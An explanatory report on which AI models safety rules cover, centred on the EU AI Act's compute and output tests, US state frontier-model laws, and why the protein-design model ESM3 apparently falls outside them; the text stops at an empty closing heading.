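# Which AI models safety standards cover and which they leave out

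## Kinds of AI model and kinds of safety rule

AI safety rules are the laws, technical standards and company policies meant to keep AI models from doing serious harm. None applies to every model. Each has a scope rule, a test for which models it covers, and this test can include one model and leave out another of similar size.

A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train it. A chatbot's text model trained with 10^24 FLOP probably counts as a "general-purpose AI model" under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the Commission's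 *General FAQ*. The largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took slightly more compute to train, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024). Yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The two models differ mostly in that one produces text and the other produces proteins.

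### How models differ

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output. In supervised learning, the developer supplies labelled examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and the model learns to predict the answer. Unsupervised learning needs no labels. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) describes its aim as reconstructing the input, as when a language model predicts the next piece of a text from its start, or ESM3 predicts the hidden parts of a protein from the rest. ESM3's training score is the average log-probability it gave to the true values of the hidden parts, so the score improves as it gives those values higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model has no right answer to copy. It produces an output, and a reward or penalty makes it more or less likely to do the same again.

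Large language models usually go through three stages of training, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, images or audio. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a set of radiology images. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or, in maths and code, correct ones.

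Whether a model keeps learning after release also matters. The developer of a language model normally finishes training before release and makes later changes in batches, by fine-tuning the model further or connecting it to a database of recent facts. The developer decides on each batch and could test it. Other models keep learning while people use them, so a recommender that retrained on last night's clicks is no longer exactly the model that somebody tested last month.

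Apart from how they learn, models differ in their inputs and outputs and in how general they are. Generality is the hardest of these to define. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays only chess, shogi and Go, while a large language model can draft a contract or debug a program. ESM3 falls between the two. It can predict a protein's shape, label its function or invent a new protein, but it works only with proteins, and the AI Act leaves open whether breadth within one field counts as generality.

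Models are easier to classify by size. ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and the larger ones solve harder design problems. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. It appeals to people who write rules largely because it reflects both in a single figure.

Models also differ in how they are released. A developer can publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and change (open weights), offer access only through its own servers, or keep the model in-house. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open weights, and that users can remove safeguards from them more easily. ESM3 is a mixed case here too. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the smallest version, while the two larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filtering.

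A model family is a group of models alike in how they learn, what data they take in and what they produce. These are the main ones, with an example or two of each:

| Family | Example | Input and output | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Text, images or audio in; text and code out | Predicts the next piece of text, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Image | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Written description in; picture out | Removes artificial noise from captioned pictures |
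| Protein or genome | ESM3 for proteins, Evo 2 for DNA | Partial sequence in; completed or new sequence out | Fills in hidden parts (ESM3) or predicts the next DNA letter (Evo 2) |
| Robot control | OpenVLA | Camera image and instruction in; arm movements out | Copies recorded demonstrations |
| Game-playing | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Board position in; move out | Reinforcement learning, by playing itself |
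| Recommendation | YouTube's recommender | Viewing history in; ranked list of videos out | Predicts what viewers will watch, from records of what they watched |
| Scoring or prediction | COMPAS, a tool in US courts | Defendant's record and answers in; risk score for reoffending out | Statistical fit to past cases |

### Four kinds of safety practice

Binding law is the kind of safety rule that carries penalties. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would begin fully enforcing the duties of general-purpose model providers, including through fines. The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. Their providers must test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

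Technical standards take longer to develop. Experts agree on a text, and a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approves it and reviews it every few years. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) discusses several, including ISO 31000 on managing any kind of risk, ISO/IEC 23894 on applying ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. A standard is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that the AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, so a developer can be formally within a standard's scope but find little in it that applies to its models.

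Developers also write their own policies. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks. It sets thresholds and describes what happens when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks are more concrete than the standards and quicker to change, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they often don't state what counts as a risk or why a threshold was chosen. ESM3's developers made a looser promise. Biohub's *ESM3* page lists a "responsible development framework" with commitments to evaluate the risk of models before public deployment and to take precautions.

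The remaining kind is a safeguard in the model itself or in the software around it, such as filtered training data, trained refusals or an output filter. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed virus data from the training set of the open version of ESM3, its protein model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to the card, the company also filtered harmful keywords out of the training data describing protein function.

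A model that the law does not cover can still have safeguards, but the company provides them voluntarily. If the Act does not cover ESM3, EvolutionaryScale could leave the filtering out of its next version without breaching any of the Act's duties on model providers.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

A safety rule can apply to a model or to what somebody does with it. This distinction is similar to the one between a model and a system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Under the AI Act's recitals, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model likewise becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

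The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Its rules on models cover only general-purpose ones, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. Systems come under other parts of the law, including a chapter on high-risk systems that applies largely according to what a system is for. The rules on models therefore don't cover a model that only scores loan applicants. But if a bank builds that model into its lending software, the software comes under the high-risk chapter, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Similarly, software that reads medical scans doesn't have to be general-purpose or large to come under the rules on medical devices.

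Rules on uses are not enough on their own. They work well when the use is declared and the user is easy to find, as with a hospital or a bank, but badly against someone who downloads open weights and does not disclose the purpose. Companies that build products on a general model also often cannot see how it behaves or where it fails unless the provider tells them, which is the Commission's stated reason for putting duties on the provider.

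Rules on models also have a weakness. Aspen Digital notes that discrimination, manipulative design and errors also come from decision systems that have been in use for decades. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. If an old scoring system and a new language model can both discriminate, it is unclear whether discrimination is specific to either.

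### Two ways for a scope rule to fail

A scope rule determines which models a safety standard covers, and it can go wrong in two ways. It can include a harmless model, making the developer pay for tests and paperwork that protect nobody, or leave out a dangerous one, whose developer then has no duties under the standard. Broadening or narrowing the rule mostly trades one error for the other.

Suppose that 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test correctly identifies 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. The rule then covers about 59 models, of which about 50 are harmless. Narrowing the test could reduce the number of harmless models covered to 25, but it might then miss perhaps three dangerous models instead of one. Whether the narrower test is better depends on how the harm from missing a dangerous model compares with the burden of testing a harmless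 one. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, nobody knows precisely how great that harm would be.

Safety standards don't cover every model, partly because many duties make no sense outside the models they were designed for. Checking a chess program for advice on nerve agents, for example, would waste the developer's and the regulator's time. The Commission chose to identify general-purpose models by training compute and type of output for practical reasons. A great many companies have to work out whether they provide such a model, so the conditions must be simple to check, and no one can write a complete list of the tasks that such a model should be able to do. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

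The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech may meet the test, having taken 10^24 FLOP to train and producing text, but it is excluded because it does one narrow job. A model that fails the test can still be included if it turns out to be general.

But these exceptions correct only errors in judging whether a model is general-purpose. The Act uses compute and output type as stand-ins for generality, and generality as a stand-in for danger. Only a general-purpose model can count as having systemic risk, so a narrow model is left out however dangerous it is. Aspen Digital also worries that developers may tune their models to come in just under a compute threshold without making them any safer.

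### A limit on purpose

Some documents leave models out on purpose, for stated reasons. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance written mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It supplements two broader documents, ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Developers of narrow models can still use those, so this limit does little harm.

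The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Its scope matters because governments may well treat it as the account of what is known. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of capability, whereas the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That seems a fair reason to narrow a report, which imposes no duties on anyone, but it would be a weaker reason to narrow a law unless another law covered the rest.

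The *International AI Safety Report* has a table of types of general-purpose AI, with rows for language systems, image generators, video generators, robotics, AI agents and predictors of biomolecular structure, but none for game-playing, recommendation or scoring. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose AI as not specialised for one function or domain, which would seem to exclude protein models, but they include these models because people can adapt them to other tasks. For example, a model that learned to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind or design certain peptides. They list AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. The report therefore counts protein models as general-purpose AI, whereas Qureshi and colleagues read the Commission's guidelines as excluding them.

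## Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have built compute thresholds into their rules largely because one can calculate, at least in principle, whether a model took more than, say, 10^25 operations to train. Deciding whether a protein model is general-purpose, by contrast, depends on how one reads the definition.

### How developers estimate training compute

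A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For many such models, a developer can estimate the training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

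The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives this formula as an approximation for some large "dense" language models built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. Other models use only a fraction of theirs, so setting P to their total parameter count would overstate their compute.

One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A university laboratory might train a small protein model, also a dense transformer, with 50 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, each of which is an amino acid, a building block of proteins. That would take 6 × (5 × 10^7) × (5 × 10^9), or 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 50,000 times less.

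A developer can also work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. The Commission applies this formula to an image generator that took 200,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. It assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, training the small protein model would take less than three hours on a single A100.

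The formulas don't specify which computing counts. For the EU's higher threshold, the Commission generally wants providers to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25.

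### The thresholds in law

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is one of two criteria in the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, since universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51 of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk.

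Legislation from three American states defines a "frontier model" in the same words, as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. The three texts are California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 and reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

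| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Effect of crossing the threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP | None | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the output type also fits | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumption of systemic risk, for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
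| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Foundation model becomes a frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Foundation model becomes a frontier model | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Foundation model becomes a frontier model | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

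The California date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed bill, a version from before the legislative process ended, so the final wording may differ.

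A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, it must then publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A company with less revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations doesn't need a framework, but it must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

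Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had a separate threshold for biology. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The largest version of ESM3 was above this lower threshold. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. State laws still use the general threshold, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure mirrors the order's. None of the three state definitions has a lower figure for biology.

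### Models below the thresholds

Most specialised models fall far below these figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, surveyed biology models in 2026 and found that their reported training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Even the biological threshold in Biden's order would have covered only the very top of the range. Larger models may exist, because Epoch had compute figures for only a small subset of the models and knows little about what drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves.

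The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP can exclude a small language model while including an even smaller one. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the worked example falls below it. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The first model is about six times as large and may well be more capable. The exception for models that turn out to be general could still cover the larger model, but only after somebody had examined it.

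Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, usually called the parent, opens a wider gap in coverage. The small model gains some of the parent's ability at a much lower cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent need not count towards the small model's total.

Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the systemic-risk threshold. It then generates 2 trillion tokens of text. Generating text takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so this takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 10^23 or so. If the text is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, but the small model's total is still only 1.7 × 10^24. The presumption of systemic risk doesn't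 apply, however much of the parent's ability the small model has acquired.

The guidelines may offer a way around this. They treat everything a provider develops from its own large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to define. If a company distils its own systemic-risk model, the Commission might therefore regard the result as the same model. It is unclear how this fits with the rule on counting compute, and it may not help when one company distils another's model.

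The bill that the New York State Senate first considered had two definitions of a frontier model, the second of which covered models made by distillation. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* suggests that by December 2025 this clause applied only where the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act copies California's definition and has no such clause. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a distilled model that took less than 10^26 operations to train can fall outside the framework even when the same company made the model it was distilled from.

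Some models get much of their ability from computing done after training. They generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and often do better on hard problems the more they generate. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to generate 100,000. This computing doesn't count as training compute, which under the AI Act covers only work done to improve the model before deployment. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does count, in the EU and in the three states. But two models with the same training compute can still differ a good deal in what they achieve, depending on how much computing their users pay for.

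### The case for compute

Compute is one of the few things a developer can know about a model before it exists, when nobody can yet test it for dangerous capabilities. Large training runs need chips that a company has to reserve in advance. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations.

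Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Lawmakers require it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. It does less well on the third because the developer holds most of the records, but a dispute about chips and running time is still easier to settle than one about whether a model is dangerous.

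A high threshold also exempts small developers, which the Californian legislature gave as one of its aims. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost hundreds of millions. A university laboratory training a protein model can tell without legal advice that it is far below the threshold.

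This makes the revenue test harder to justify. Anyone who can pay for a training run of that size can presumably afford to write a safety framework, whatever their revenue was last year. Under the test, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and face only California's lighter duties.

Compute can also serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and the EU uses it partly in this way. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to show that it lacks high-impact capabilities, with benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it considers safeguards part of the provider's obligations. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold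 as having systemic risk. The American definitions have no similar procedure for individual models, so the law doesn't cover a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous.

A compute threshold works better the less often it exempts models that should have been examined. For language models, such mistakes are probably tolerably rare, because developers train them on broadly similar mixtures of text, and more compute has tended to make them more capable in general.

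### The case against compute

The main weakness of these thresholds is that the formula for training compute includes the number of tokens but not their content. Suppose one developer trains a model on ten billion letters of plant DNA, and another trains a model of the same size on ten billion letters from the genomes of viruses that infect people. Both models have the same training compute, but a biosecurity expert would worry only about the second.

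Epoch's survey suggests that this is a serious problem in biology, where progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. Epoch adds that compute may matter even less for the capabilities that people could misuse. If that is right, a lower threshold for biology, like the one in Biden's order, would only partly fix the problem. It would cover the largest biological models, which may not be the most dangerous ones, but would miss a small model trained on well-chosen data about pathogens.

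Training compute is also harder to estimate for models other than language models. Most language models use one of a few well-understood designs, whereas Epoch found many less common designs in biology, for which no simple formula exists. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, because a laboratory that knows which chips it used, and for how long, can apply the hardware formula to any model.

Over time, a fixed threshold comes to cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should. As chips become cheaper, more developers cross it, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. Meanwhile, more efficient training methods let models reach a given level of ability with less compute. If a dangerous capability took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and the compute needed halved every year, it would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, far below a threshold set at 10^25. Raising the threshold would exempt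 the developers who no longer belong above it but would also miss more of the efficient models, so no single figure can correct both errors.

In Europe, the pressure to update the threshold comes mostly from the growing number of models above it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. It can make the change through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that can change the number without reopening the whole law.

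LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order would be odd if the Commission aimed to rely less on compute, since it would need better criteria to judge models some other way.

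The threshold doesn't appear to have changed since. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The version of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

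The EU's other test for systemic risk is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to change as the technology advances, which keeps the strictest duties on the leading developers. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as useful for that purpose after a better model comes out, and a standard that rises with the most advanced models could eventually stop covering it.

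In the findings that open SB 53 (in AGORA's copy), California's legislature says that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold through the yearly review, but the legislature would have to enact it. Even a threshold of 10^23 would not necessarily cover a protein model, because a frontier model must first be a foundation model, with broad training data and general output.

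## Tests of generality and type of output

The EU's and California's rules on large models apply only to models that are general. Whether a model is general is hard to judge in cases such as ESM3, which can do many things with proteins but little else. The European Commission has published a test of generality with worked examples, while California has only the definition in its statute.

### The definition in the AI Act

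Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of a variety of other systems and applications. The last condition excludes very little, because developers can build almost any model into other software. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends mostly on its generality and range of tasks. The Act doesn't define significant generality, or specify how many tasks make a wide range or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

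The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims, give some guidance on which models count as general. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of the data. Recital 99, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 99 Example of AI model with general-purpose*, gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they can flexibly produce content in forms such as "text, audio, images or video".

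ESM3 fits Recital 98 well because even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters and it was trained with self-supervision. It fits Recital 99 badly because it produces none of the four kinds of content listed there. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act is ambiguous about biological models, which seems right. The words "such as" and "typical" allow other kinds of content, but they are weak evidence that legislators wanted to include proteins.

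### The Commission's test

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines replace these open questions with a test that developers can apply fairly quickly. Under paragraph 17, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The language can be text, including computer code, or audio, including speech. For this threshold, developers count only the computing that directly changed the model's parameters. They can leave out computing used to generate artificial training data, which they must count towards the higher threshold for systemic risk.

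The Commission explains its choice of these outputs in paragraph 19. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually do less than language models, but includes them because people can use images and videos for many purposes.

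The claim about language is plausible, since contracts, medical advice and computer programs are all text, and it is a good reason to expect a large language model to be general. But it doesn't show that a model with some other output must be narrow. The Commission allows for this in paragraph 20, which makes exceptions for models that are narrower or more general than the test suggests.

Shortly before the duties began in August 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the test's level of compute, and another 126 that may be above it. Providers have to decide for themselves whether the duties apply to them. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

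The Commission can revise the guidelines whenever it needs to, and it has mentioned benchmarks as a possible future test of generality. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, instead dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. This is probably an error rather than evidence of a revision, because the update describes the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the Commission's page still showed no newer version on 1 May 2026. A revision in the summer of 2026 is possible, but a wrong year is a much simpler explanation.

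### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the test to ten imaginary models. Each took 10^24 FLOP to train, except for one weak text model that took 10^22.

| What the model does | Does it pass on compute and output? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text, but with 10^22 FLOP and few abilities | No, too little compute | No |
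| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Composes music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Makes sound effects | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | No, wrong output | No |
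| Models weather or physical systems | No, wrong output | No |

Eight of the excluded models took 10^24 FLOP to train, and six of those meet the criteria for both compute and output. The Commission excludes these six only because they are narrow, a reason that is supposed to apply only in exceptional cases. A developer with an unusual model therefore can't rely on compute and output alone and also has to judge how many distinct tasks the model can do, even though the test was meant to make that judgment easier. The Commission presumably chose awkward examples on purpose, so they don't show that the test misclassifies most real models.

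The Commission also applies the output test more loosely than it wrote it. Paragraph 17 requires a model to turn text into images, yet the Commission accepts that a model that sharpens photographs meets the test, apparently because it generates images of some kind. That model is still excluded because it is too narrow, but the example suggests that the list of outputs is a rough guide and that arguments based on its exact wording may not succeed.

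Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the test can still be included if it is general enough, but none of the ten examples shows such a model. A developer of protein models would need that example. The closest ones are the chess and weather models, which the Commission excludes on the assumption that they can do only a few things.

### What ESM3 can do

ESM3 represents a protein as a sequence of amino acids, a three-dimensional structure, and keywords for its function. Hayes and colleagues converted all three into tokens so that one model could process them together. Each structure token is one of 4,096 codes for the local shape around an amino acid.

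Because any of these tokens could be hidden during training, ESM3 can fill in whichever ones a user leaves blank. It can predict a structure from a sequence, or propose a sequence that should fold into a given structure. It can also generate a new protein from a few keywords or from no input at all.

ESM3 does several of these tasks well. Its largest version predicted protein structures slightly better than ESMFold, an earlier structure-prediction model, with an average score of 0.895 against 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hayes and colleagues also gave ESM3 the active site of trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and asked for a much shorter protein. ESM3 reduced the enzyme from 223 amino acids to 150 and kept the active site almost unchanged, although this was checked only with structure-prediction software.

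Another design worked in the laboratory. The researchers prompted ESM3 with the structure of a few amino acids at the core of a natural green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. According to EvolutionaryScale, the first 96 designs they tested included one very different from any natural protein but 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. Starting from that design, they tested another 96 and found one about as bright as the natural ones. Its sequence matches that of its closest known relative at only 58 per cent of positions.

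A biologist would probably call structure prediction, enzyme design and function labelling distinct tasks. The Act requires a wide range of distinct tasks, and ESM3's range could count as wide when compared with other protein models but not when compared with a chatbot.

### How much compute each version took

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the Commission's threshold. This appears to be a mistake. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, and list much lower figures for the others:

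| Version of ESM3 | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, shorter run | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | 0.7% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, longer run | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% |
| 7.7 billion parameters | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 25% |
| 98.5 billion parameters | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1,070% |

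The formula compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens supports these figures. For the largest version, it gives 6 × (9.85 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12), or 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to process about 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute, which is 165 times the number of unique tokens in ESM3's training data.

Hayes and colleagues compared the downloadable version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, with ESM3-small, an unfiltered model of the same size and compute. The downloadable version therefore almost certainly took less than a thirtieth of the compute in the Commission's test.

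The finding that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 holds despite this correction. If anything, the gap is wider than Qureshi and colleagues thought. They concentrated on the open version because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run privately, and that version meets neither the compute criterion nor the output criterion. Only the largest version meets the compute criterion, and its developer already restricts access to it.

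The result is different under Recital 98, which refers to parameters rather than compute. The Commission meant its compute threshold to match a billion-parameter model, but it derived the figure from language and image models. The small version of ESM3 has at least a billion parameters but was trained on far fewer tokens than those models. The Act also leaves open whether a few hundred billion protein tokens are "a large amount of data".

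### Whether protein sequences are a language

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) offers two readings of the guidelines that would bring the largest version of ESM3 within the rules. Hopkins, a health security policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the Commission to decide whether the rules cover biological models as a group.

The word "language" in paragraph 17 could be read to include protein sequences. The Commission doesn't specify human language, and it mentions "natural language" only in its examples. Amino acids combine into proteins somewhat as words combine into sentences, and developers make this comparison too. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 a "frontier language model for the life sciences". If protein sequences count as language, the largest version of ESM3 passes both parts of the test.

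The Commission's treatment of code gives this reading some support, since code is not natural language either, yet it counts as text. But people read and write code, and a model that writes it can automate many tasks. Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines leave little room for anything other than human language, because the Commission chose language for its use in communicating and reasoning, and mentions speech as one of its forms.

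The chess example is also hard to reconcile with Hopkins's reading. Players record chess moves in a standard notation, with rules about which move can follow which. If any meaningful sequence of symbols were a language, a chess model could pass the output test by printing its moves, but the Commission evidently doesn't expect such a model to pass.

A user can prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, such as "extracellular region", and it can return keywords like these as output. Qureshi and colleagues' claim that it receives no human-language input at any stage is therefore slightly too strong. Hayes and colleagues trained it with a vocabulary of about 68,000 keywords. Returning them probably doesn't amount to generating language, because ESM3 picks them from a fixed list and can't put them into a sentence.

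Even if the Commission treated protein sequences as language, its rules would also not cover the open version of ESM3, which would still fall below the compute threshold. The Commission would regulate the version that already has access controls but not the open one, which has none.

### Whether generality within biology is enough

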